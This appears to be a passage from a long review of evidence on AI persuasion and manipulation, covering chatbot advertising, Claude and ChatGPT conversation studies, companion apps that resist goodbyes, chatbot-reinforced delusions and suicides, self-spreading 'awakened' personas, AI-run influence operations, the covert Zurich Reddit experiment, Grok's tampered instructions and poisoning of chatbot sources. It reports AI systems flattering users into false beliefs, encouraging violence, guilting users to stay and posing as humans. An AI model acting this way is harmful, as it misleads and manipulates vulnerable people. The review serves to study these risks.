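Participants had little at stake. About two thirds accepted a dollar in place of their book, although the books cost $7.40 on average. People who had heard a sales pitch kept their book about as often as everyone else. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction, but it would also happen if most people didn't much mind which book they got. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5 per cent of those in the sales-pitch groups switched from keeping the book to taking the money.

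Language models seldom refuse to promote products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which most of 23 models, after mild encouragement from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Asking for a table comparing the options prevented such recommendations in the twelve models the paper tested. Few customers would think to ask for one, though, because they often don't notice the advertising. In research summarised by *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people frequently missed personalised advertisements in a chatbot's answers, and trusted the chatbot less when it disclosed them.

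Advertising in chatbots is now a large business. Google put advertisements in its AI-written search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025 and had extended them to eleven more countries by December. ChatGPT began showing advertisements in February 2026. By October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model infers from the conversation what the user wants, and advertisers bid for the space in an auction.

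The labelled advertisements that OpenAI began testing beneath ChatGPT's replies are closer to the neutral placement in the book experiment than to the sales pitch. They have probably not changed behaviour much so far. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion in August, when ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, or less than a dollar a year per user. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that advertising agencies were complaining of poor results around the same time. The book experiment suggests that a company could sell far more by letting advertisers influence the answer itself, which gives it a strong reason to try.

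### Influence without a willing listener

A feed doesn't need people to agree to a conversation, so it can have a larger average effect than a chatbot even if it moves each person it reaches by less. For a crude comparison, if a campaign offered everyone on a platform a chat as persuasive as Velez and colleagues' open conversation, which moved people by 0.36 SD, and 0.9 per cent accepted, as in the Facebook test, the average user would move by about 0.003 SD. Switching on X's algorithm moved people by 0.12 SD, about 40 times as much. The true advantage is smaller, because most users of X already have the algorithm switched on and may have moved long ago.

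Choosing what people see influences them most when they have no firm view and no other source of information, such as Americans asked to choose an Australian prime minister. The effect also depends on what people are already inclined to like. The shift on X seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats shown posts by the same algorithm hardly changed. Whoever runs a feed can push many people slightly in one direction, but has much less control over what any one of them believes or does.

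## Conversation records and reports of harmed users

Most of the experiments described so far measured average effects on a few thousand people, so they could easily miss rare, extreme effects. If a chatbot badly distorted the beliefs of one user in 10,000, a trial with 3,160 people would probably not include any such user. Companies that run chatbots can look for these cases in millions of real conversations, and some people who believe a chatbot harmed them have given researchers their chat records.

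### Distorted beliefs, values and actions in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from about a week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower someone by leading them to believe false things about reality, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting the economy first when they care more about the forest, or write a public comment for them that misstates their view.

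The researchers usually couldn't see what users valued or did next, so they mainly rated each conversation's potential for each kind of harm, from none to severe. A conversation had severe potential to distort beliefs if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot. About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076 per cent) met this standard. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Fewer conversations had severe potential to distort values, with users systematically leaving moral judgements to Claude, or to distort actions, with users handing over many of their decisions.

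In some conversations, the harm seemed to have already happened. About 720 conversations in the sample (roughly 0.048 per cent) contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and about 270 (0.018 per cent) contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. Some users had ended relationships or confronted people because of conspiracy theories Claude had endorsed. Others had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then immediately regretted it and written things like "it wasn't me".

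Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as a minimum, because people who regret following an AI's advice may never return to tell it. But the figures could also be too high. The classifier's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but on a four-level scale it could still have rated many moderate conversations as severe.

Claude rarely invented the false beliefs. Usually the user arrived with a suspicion or a hope, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on the idea and asked again. So Claude may have made these people much more certain of their beliefs, but the records don't show that it could have led them to different ones.

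Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and to those in which someone had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average only where there were signs that someone had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, or had adopted Claude's values over their own. This makes sense because one of the main signs was that the user expressed regret, whereas people who have adopted a false belief usually don't know it is false. The ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and nobody knows whether the same users would have liked a franker reply even more.

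The study also has some evidence on whether attached users are easier to influence, which the attachment trials left open. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, signs of actual harm were more common when the user was strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. Attachment may have made these users easier to influence, but people who are attached to a chatbot probably also tell it more about what they did afterwards.

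### ChatGPT users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07 per cent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users at the time, this came to about 560,000 people in the first group and about 1.2 million in each of the others.

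These figures include people whose crisis had nothing to do with ChatGPT. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so more than two million of those 800 million users would probably have had it anyway.

OpenAI also warns that its detection system raises false alarms. Suppose a condition affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it is right 99 per cent of the time. Among a million people, the test would correctly flag 99 of the 100 who have the condition and wrongly flag about 10,000 who don't, so 99 per cent of its alarms would be false. OpenAI gives no error rate for its own system. The true numbers could be much lower than its estimates, or higher if the system misses many people.

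### Companion apps that object to goodbyes

Some companion apps send messages that look like tactics, unlike the agreeable replies in the Claude records, which may still have distorted people's judgement. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations with each app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving.

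Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of replies were manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5 per cent and Replika at 31 per cent. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies, so companies can evidently build a companion that lets people leave.

The researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. When people said goodbye, Jessie either wished them well or used one of five tactics from the apps. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

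| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time people stayed | Average messages they sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demand for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
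| Claim to need the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five tactics increased engagement. De Freitas and colleagues describe the increase as up to 14-fold, but even the best tactic kept people for less than a minute and a half longer than a friendly farewell did. In a sample of the conversations that continued, about three quarters of people repeated that they were leaving. Many replied out of politeness, and some replied to tell Jessie off. Curiosity explained why people stayed after the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effect, though people might feel more guilt towards a companion they had known for a year.

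In a later experiment, the tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app and criticise it to others, especially when the companion sounded needy or controlling. The covert campaign in the eight-week trial did similar commercial harm.

The most common tactic in the apps was one of the least effective, which suggests that nobody had carefully tuned these replies to keep people online. The replies may come partly from the stories and chats the models learned from, in which lovers often beg each other to stay. The functional definition of manipulation doesn't require a plan, so a plea from software that claims to need its user is manipulation whether or not anyone designed it.

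### Delusions and deaths

A delusion is a fixed belief that someone keeps despite strong evidence against it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and most of the chatbot's messages came from GPT-4o. An AI labelled every message, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

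More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2 per cent the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after a message that expressed romantic interest. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. One of the 19 users tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet. Another fell in love with the chatbot, came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while messaging it.

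Doctors have described similar cases, often with other possible causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but drugs had set off his manic episode. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot log held thousands of messages from the previous three months. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She came to hospital with hallucinations and delusions of grandeur, but she also had a fever and had not slept for a week, and severe sleep loss alone can cause hallucinations.

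Several deaths have led to lawsuits. Two of the best-known cases concern Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT, both of whom died by suicide. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included addiction, delusions and suicide. OpenAI reports that a court has since combined a number of cases about ChatGPT and mental health into a single proceeding in California. A lawsuit begins with one side's account of events, but courts can order a company to hand over conversation records and internal documents that researchers would otherwise never see.

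### The proposed feedback loop

Several groups of clinicians and researchers explain the delusions by a feedback loop between an agreeable model and a vulnerable user. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, present it as a hypothesis and stress that "AI-induced psychosis" is not an established diagnosis. Roughly, the loop works like this:

1. A user who is lonely, ill or short of sleep mentions an odd idea.
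2. The model, which tends to tell users what they want to hear, agrees and adds details.
3. The user takes this as confirmation and comes back with a stronger version.
4. The model bases its next reply on the conversation so far, which now treats the idea as a fact.

Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that Dana thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that her neighbours are spying on her, or odds of 1 to 99. She asks her assistant about it ten times, it agrees each time, and she doubles the odds after each agreement. They rise to 1,024 to 99 (2¹⁰ = 1,024), a probability of about 91 per cent. But if the assistant would have agreed whether or not the neighbours were spying, its agreement was not evidence, and her estimate should still be 1 per cent.

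Most people would stop well before the tenth question because they would discount the flattery or mention the idea to a friend who dismissed it. This is why Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, think the user's existing vulnerabilities matter as much as the model's sycophancy and made-up facts.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on excerpts from the chat logs of 18 harmed users. Each model replied to the last message in an excerpt, and an AI judged the reply. The original chatbots had behaved in ways linked to delusions, such as endorsing one, in 86.2 per cent of replies, compared with 15.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 and about 70 per cent for a version of Grok 4.20. Comparing the newer models with the original replies overstates the improvement, because the researchers had picked excerpts in which those replies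 were bad. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, its rate was only 50.3 per cent, so a fall from about 50 to 16 per cent is a fairer measure of OpenAI's progress.

Models also did worse after longer conversations. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the AI failed to discourage self-harm 30.0 per cent of the time, rising to 41.1 per cent when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. This fits the fourth step of the loop.

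The effect on users is harder to test, since no ethics board would let researchers try to give people delusions. The closest evidence comes from the conspiracy experiments described earlier, in which an AI made undecided people believe a false theory more strongly. But those people were not ill, and a correction quickly reversed the effect.

### Users who defended a model or spread its words

Some users have acted on an AI's behalf without any sign of delusion. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the slogan "keep4o", many because they regarded the old model as a friend or partner, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Customers have also campaigned for products that can't talk. After Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985, protests brought the old one back in less than three months. Unlike Coke, though, GPT-4o could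 help its supporters write their protest letters.

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez describes a pattern found by looking through hundreds of Reddit accounts, which became common in April 2025. Users, nearly always of GPT-4o, announced that their AI had "awakened" as a persona with its own character, then began posting the persona's manifestos about spirals, recursion and consciousness. Some shared "seeds", prompts meant to awaken a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, or "spores", files for restoring a particular persona later or on another model. Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer version of ChatGPT, and they worked about half the time. Some users eventually stopped writing their own posts and only passed on the AI's.

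Lopez thought most of these people were unlikely to start such a project by themselves. If so, the personas reached the third level of the five-level scale, where a charismatic leader gives people goals they never had. Like human leaders, the personas influenced only some people. Those who used cannabis or psychedelics heavily, had a mental illness or brain injury, or were interested in mysticism seemed more susceptible. Most cases did not involve psychosis, and many looked harmless.

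Lopez compares the personas to parasites, which can live off a host without intending anything. Similarly, the chain letters that survive are those with instructions to copy them, whatever the first author intended. Personas whose messages include requests to spread seeds will become more common than those whose messages don't.

Lopez goes further and treats the persona as an agent with interests of its own. The posts can't establish this, because a model that had learned from mystical writing and science fiction might produce the same manifestos without having any interests. *Persona Parasitology*, a reply to Lopez, points out that the comparison with parasites has mostly been used as a description, and considers what predictions would follow from it. One possible test is whether seeds get better at spreading over time, as real parasites would. Public posts also make it hard to tell believers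 from people playing a game, and they leave out users who tried a seed, got bored and never mentioned it.

### Frequency, cause and intention

Chat logs from harmed users are good evidence that a chatbot can have an extreme influence on some people. They show the chatbot supplying ideas and encouragement as a user's belief grew, so it is hard to argue that the chatbot had no effect. This influence required only text, without special images or brain devices.

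Such cases can't show how common the problem is. Moore and colleagues left out logs with no sign of delusion, so all 19 of their participants showed some by design. Nobody knows how many people had similar conversations and weren't harmed.

It is hard to establish that a chatbot caused someone's illness, even when the timing suggests it did. In a typical population, roughly 25 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. Among 800 million people, that is 200,000 new cases a year, so even if ChatGPT were harmless, many people would be using it when their illness began. Someone may also talk to a chatbot all night because they are becoming manic. Delusions often involve the technology of the time. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 work on patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them, in one case through invisible wires.

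Researchers could learn more by comparing psychiatric admissions before and after a company changes its model. Lopez found hardly any cases before January 2025, then a sharp rise within days of an update to GPT-4o on 27 March, which hints that admissions might also rise after such a change. But people on Reddit copy each other, and a fashion spreading among them could produce an equally sudden rise.

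These cases differ from control over a mind mainly because none of them shows that anyone chose the outcome. OpenAI gained nothing when a user came to believe that the company was committing genocide. The same model family encouraged one person's plans for a church and another's thoughts of violence, in each case following the user's lead.

Someone could still try to exploit the loop, for example with a chatbot that agreed only with ideas that suited its owner. Users would first have to come up with those ideas themselves or get them from the chatbot, and the eight-week trial suggests that brief hints alone would have little effect.

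### Product changes, laws and a bankruptcy

Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported OpenAI's September 2025 announcement that it was starting to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models. The update described in OpenAI's October report also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared replies to difficult messages and judged that the new GPT-5 gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

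OpenAI has also been working on safeguards that keep working in long conversations, where *DelusionEval* found that models do worse. It later introduced "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise a risk that becomes clear only over many messages. These summaries cover self-harm and harm to others, so they wouldn't protect Dana from an assistant that was steering her towards a new phone.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell users in certain circumstances that they are talking to AI. California's law also adds protections for children, such as regular reminders to take a break, and lets people sue over violations. These rules address the worst outcomes, but their main requirements would not stop a companion from begging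 an adult to stay in a conversation.

Character.AI went further than the law required when it ended open-ended conversations for under-18s in 2025. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, partly because of families' lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blames high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

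The bankruptcy raised the question of who would get the users' conversations. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to protect the conversations. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. The deal excludes the accounts and data of under-18s and still needs the court's approval. Adults' chat histories would go to the new owner so that these users can keep talking to their characters. Many of them have told a companion about their moods, fears and romantic lives, so a company they have never dealt with would hold the information a manipulator would most want.

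## Political campaigns and covert influence operations

An influence operation is an organised and usually covert effort to shift public opinion, often through fake accounts. Its organisers choose what they want people to believe, whereas nobody seems to have chosen what the harmed users in the previous section came to believe. The organisers can now use AI at almost every stage, but most of them are outsiders, so they have to win attention first.

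### How an operation works

Suppose a mining company wants voters to support a new mine, and wants the support to look spontaneous. It hires an agency, which works roughly like this:

1. The agency creates a few hundred social media accounts with invented names, AI-generated faces and short biographies. For some weeks the accounts post about football and the weather, so that the platform's detection software classes them as ordinary users.
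2. Someone decides on the message, and a language model rewrites it in hundreds of different voices.
3. Some of the accounts post these versions. The rest like and share them to make the view look popular, and reply to real people who have followers of their own.
4. The agency counts the views and likes, reports them to the company, and makes more of whatever did best.

AI has made the accounts and the writing much cheaper. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one person in Bangladesh who used a program to request batches of 15 fake headlines, three detailed fake stories and 15 image-generator prompts from Claude. The person went through 29 Claude accounts and produced at least 1,500 headlines. AI can also help with office work, as when a Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic used Claude to draft employment contracts that demanded loyalty to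 Russia and to advise on which staff to fire.

Using AI to produce more propaganda does not necessarily make it less persuasive. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a website with ties to Russia before and after it adopted AI. After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers found them about as persuasive as the old ones.

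AI helps less with getting real people to read this material. Fake accounts can engage with each other's posts, which also makes the agency's figures unreliable. An agency that sells influence has an obvious reason to show inflated figures to clients who can't check them. A platform built to influence Malaysian elections let users set how many artificial views each politician should receive, and someone requested a million for the prime minister.

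### The Breakout Scale

Researchers grade the reach of an operation on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, an investigator of online propaganda, published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. It has six categories:

1. The message stays in one community on one platform.
2. It appears on several platforms, or reaches several communities on one platform, but not both.
3. It appears on several platforms and real communities pick it up.
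4. It crosses into other media, such as newspapers or radio.
5. Celebrities or other very prominent people repeat it.
6. It leads to a change of policy or some other concrete action, or it carries a call for violence.

The lower categories are based on how far a message spreads, and only the top one requires anything like an effect. A fake video that a million people share to mock it would rank higher than a lie that convinces 500 members of one Facebook group.

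### Operations that AI companies caught

Anthropic describes nine influence operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI publishes similar accounts. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two campaigns that probably came from China, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers a sham research institute. The table shows a selection of these operations.

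| Operation | What the operators produced | Category | Known audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan tweets posing as grassroots opinion (Anthropic) | Batches of exactly 50 tweets praising a minister or attacking the opposition | One | None found outside the network |
| "Tech and Tariffs", linked to China (OpenAI) | Comments and cartoons attacking US trade policy | One | Little or no engagement |
| Fake newsrooms traced to a French advertising agency (Anthropic) | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 websites, in around 20 languages | Two | Little engagement |
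| Malaysian election platform (Anthropic) | About 1,000 fake X accounts, and a targeting system for all 222 constituencies | Two | Only the operators' own figures |
| International Burke Institute, promoted from Russia (OpenAI) | Posts advertising a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia | Low Three | Few views for most posts, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each |
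| Radio content in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) | Daily scripts and posts favouring Russia and attacking France | Four | Listeners to an established radio station, number unknown |

The radio operation got the highest grade because the station already had listeners. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created the station in 2017, and AI only helped fill the airtime. Anthropic likewise found the largest real audiences where state media carried the material. But nobody measured whether any listener's opinion changed.

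OpenAI and Anthropic don't seem to grade operations the same way. OpenAI uses Category Three when there are signs that real audiences have picked up a message. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three, although it found no evidence that the videos had reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them.

The case most like the conversation experiments had a low grade. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group in exile. The operators had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style, and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI. This avoids the attention problem, because the contacts already had a relationship with the activist. Anthropic doesn't report whether the conversations changed anyone's mind.

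Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) similarly found that propagandists use AI heavily for research, writing and translation, and have probably cloned real journalists' voices, but have gained no breakthrough from it.

These companies have interests of their own. One of OpenAI's two Chinese cases was a campaign claiming that AI data centres raise household electricity bills. OpenAI depends on new data centres, and it benefits if people associate that complaint with Beijing. However, it also states that the campaign exploited existing public concerns and had no meaningful reach.

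### The GoLaxy documents

Documents leaked from an influence operation can show plans that an AI company would never see. In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University published an analysis of such papers from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company. GoLaxy seems to have been using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). On Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues (2025) discuss the company's "Smart Propaganda System", which collects millions of pieces of data a day, builds psychological profiles of people and generates personas to address them. An opinion piece in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) connects the company's public platform to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. GoLaxy has denied building bot networks or psychological profiles.

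If the documents are accurate, GoLaxy had a system for the kind of personalised propaganda people have feared since the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The documents don't show that it worked. The candidate Beijing most opposed won Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024, and personalisation made messages only slightly more persuasive in the British experiments. Personal profiles may be more useful for deciding whom to approach or threaten than for choosing what to say.

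### Planting claims where chatbots will find them

A propagandist who can't get people to visit a website might still get its content to them through a chatbot. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and all of them learn from text that anybody can publish.

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated, and independent researchers connected it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day, before X suspended the account. The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when testers asked about it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. AI Overview cited sources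 that didn't mention the matter.

This is good evidence that a false claim can get into chatbots' answers within a day. It isn't clear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or reached them by luck, and nobody has published how many voters asked about Talarico that morning or believed the reply. Chatbots are most vulnerable when a rumour is new, because many pages repeat it and none yet refute it, a situation called a "data void".

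A network of Russian websites called Pravda, which publishes millions of articles but has few human readers, looks more like a deliberate attempt. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, tested ten chatbots on stories the network had spread and found that the chatbots repeated the stories 33 per cent of the time. Later that year, a study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* using different questions found a rate of 5 per cent. Chatbots in that study tended to cite Pravda when reliable sources had written little on the subject. NewsGuard looked for questions on which chatbots would fail, while the study's questions were closer to what users might ask, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use. The Soufan Center (2026) also reports that chatbots link to foreign propaganda only occasionally.

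### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich came closer than anyone else to measuring hidden AI persuasion among people who had not signed up for a study. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with millions of members, where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view.

From November 2024 to March 2025, the team's AI-run accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Some came from a model that saw only the post. For others, the model also received a second model's guesses about the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their Reddit history. A third group came from a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas. A researcher checked each comment before it was posted.

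In a draft summary, the team reported that the AI earned deltas at three to six times the usual rate for human commenters. Comments personalised with guesses about who the poster was succeeded 18 per cent of the time, barely more than the 17 per cent for generic comments. Linch (2026) notes in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that this placed the AI at the 98th percentile of the forum's users, while paid raters in an OpenAI test had put GPT-4o's written arguments on similar topics at about the 78th.

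The comparison makes the AI look somewhat more persuasive than it is. Many human comments on Reddit are a quick line or two, whereas the AI wrote a full argument every time. People who post there have also invited counterarguments, and a delta can mean only a slight change of view.

The AI also lied about who it was, claiming in various comments to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Some readers may have been swayed by a stranger's painful experience rather than by an argument, so the result partly measures the effect of deception. Linch thinks this is a reason to take the experiment more seriously, because anyone using AI for a real covert campaign would lie too.

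Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and its rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The team falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. The moderators learned of the experiment only when it was over. They complained to the university, which formally warned the lead researcher, and Reddit threatened legal action. The team decided not to publish, so other researchers have never been able to examine the full data.

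### When Grok brought up South Africa

Whoever altered Grok, in the incident mentioned earlier, could reach users through the chatbot itself, whereas the Zurich team had to pass its accounts off as people. On 14 May 2025, X users who asked Grok about unrelated topics, such as a baseball player's salary, got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that there is a campaign to exterminate the country's white people. Some replies expressed doubt about the claim. In others, Grok wrote that its creators had instructed it to treat the claim as real.

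Grok's maker, xAI, said that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without permission early that morning, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person. It reversed the change, began publishing Grok's instructions, and promised that staff would monitor the chatbot's replies around the clock.

The incident shows how easy it is to alter a consumer chatbot. One edit, with no retraining, affected conversations across X within hours. There is no sign that the edit persuaded anyone, and it mostly drew ridicule. A subtler instruction would have been harder to spot, but the subtler instruction used in the eight-week trial barely changed opinions.

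### The 2026 midterm elections

American campaigns had strong reasons to use AI persuasion openly in November 2026. Tadepalli reports that they spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and that Republicans, who spent about 90 per cent of it, then did badly. Campaign staff acknowledged that the advertisements weren't very effective.

A few campaigns had chatbots canvass voters by text message, which is much closer to what the experiments tested. In one campaign, 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied, and between 10 and 20 per cent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. That is only 170 to 340 of every 100,000 voters targeted, but their conversations were several times longer than those in the experiments. Anyone willing to text a campaign's chatbot for an hour may well have supported the candidate already.

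### Whether real-world AI persuasion is missing

Tadepalli's argument starts from the experiments. If AI can out-persuade experts, and every campaign and intelligence agency can use it, there should be visible results by now. He looks for them in three places:

- **Elections.** Successful AI messaging should have produced a late swing towards the Republicans, who paid for most of it, and the polls would have partly missed that swing. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.
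- **Foreign influence operations.** None of the five in OpenAI's first report on the subject, in 2024, got above Category Two. Some of the operators had ChatGPT reply to their own posts because nobody else would.
- **Everyday experience.** Investigators found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell its chips to China, and Tadepalli doubts that any of them ever changed a mind.

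Like Simon, he attributes the contrast with the experiments mainly to attention, but he adds that participants trust the AI by default. Simon points out that the same bottlenecks limit good uses of AI persuasion, such as helping people quit smoking.

The election evidence is weaker than it looks. The $187 million was spent on advertisements with AI-generated images, which are not conversations, so it is almost no evidence about chatbots. It was also less than 2 per cent of the roughly $10.8 billion in spending that AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising, had forecast for the election cycle.

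The chatbots were used too rarely to have a visible effect on the results, even if they worked perfectly. Suppose a campaign texted every voter, 1.7 per cent replied, and the conversation raised support among those who replied by 20 percentage points, about as much as in the most successful experiments on policy. Overall support would rise by 0.017 × 20 = 0.34 points. A four-point polling error, which could come from bad guesses about turnout or from news in the last week, would hide that increase.

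Everyday experience is also a poor test, because people notice the bots that write badly and judge the rest by them. Before the moderators revealed the experiment, members of r/changemyview could have sincerely said that they had never seen an AI account change anyone's mind there, even though some of them had awarded one a delta for doing so.

The reports on foreign operations share this problem, because they cover only the operations that companies caught. Anthropic often detects a campaign while its operators are still preparing it, so some operations reached few people because Anthropic stopped them early. An operator who runs an open model on their own computers leaves no record with Anthropic or OpenAI, and OpenAI notes that China's strategy emphasises open models. Two Six Technologies, a contractor that sells tools for detecting propaganda, reports that Russian and Chinese accounts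 now behave more like humans to avoid detection.

OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* makes a different objection, that likes and retweets are the wrong measure of China's "cyber special operations", which combine online manipulation with offline coercion. ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the same user also wanted it to edit status reports on a wider set of operations. An operation can succeed by frightening a dissident into silence even if its posts get no likes, but that is coercion, not evidence that AI is secretly changing minds.

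Some covert campaigns may have succeeded undetected, but such a success would be unusual. During the 2016 US election, before today's chatbots existed, a Russian organisation ran thousands of fake Twitter accounts. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) found that 1 per cent of the users they studied, mostly committed Republicans, accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to these accounts. They found no measurable connection between exposure and changes in attitudes. AI makes such accounts cheaper to run, but it doesn't by itself change who sees them. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats the effect of newer, AI-assisted campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

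Linch fears that superhuman persuasion could help an AI take over, but rates today's systems as persuaders between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional, such as a typical salesperson or diplomat. Linch gives more weight to the scarcity of visible real-world effects than to AI's success in experiments. That is reasonable because Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include capturing attention and building relationships. The estimate is less informative about people who are already listening, whom AI persuades better than professionals do.

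### AI swarms

If the main difficulty is getting people's attention, an operation could send AI into conversations that people are already having, as the Zurich team did. In January 2026, researchers warned in *Science* about AI swarms, which are large numbers of AI-controlled characters that each have a lasting identity and memory and work towards a shared goal with little human supervision. Older bots are easy to detect because they mostly post copies of the same text. Members of a swarm could each write differently, join different communities, test messages and share the ones that worked with other members.

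The researchers worry most about false consensus. People judge what is normal partly from what others appear to think, so a swarm could shift opinion without winning any argument. Dana might ignore one stranger who objects to a new housing development, but reconsider after forty accounts that appear to be her neighbours object over several months, each for a different reason. The swarm's posts could also end up in the text used to train future chatbots.

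This is a forecast, and it combines abilities that investigators have mostly seen separately. The Iranian opposition operation's agents had long-term memory and worked for several operators on a shared platform, and at least one of them held live conversations. But as of September 2026, Google had not seen anyone successfully use interactive AI bots in a live influence campaign, according to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026).

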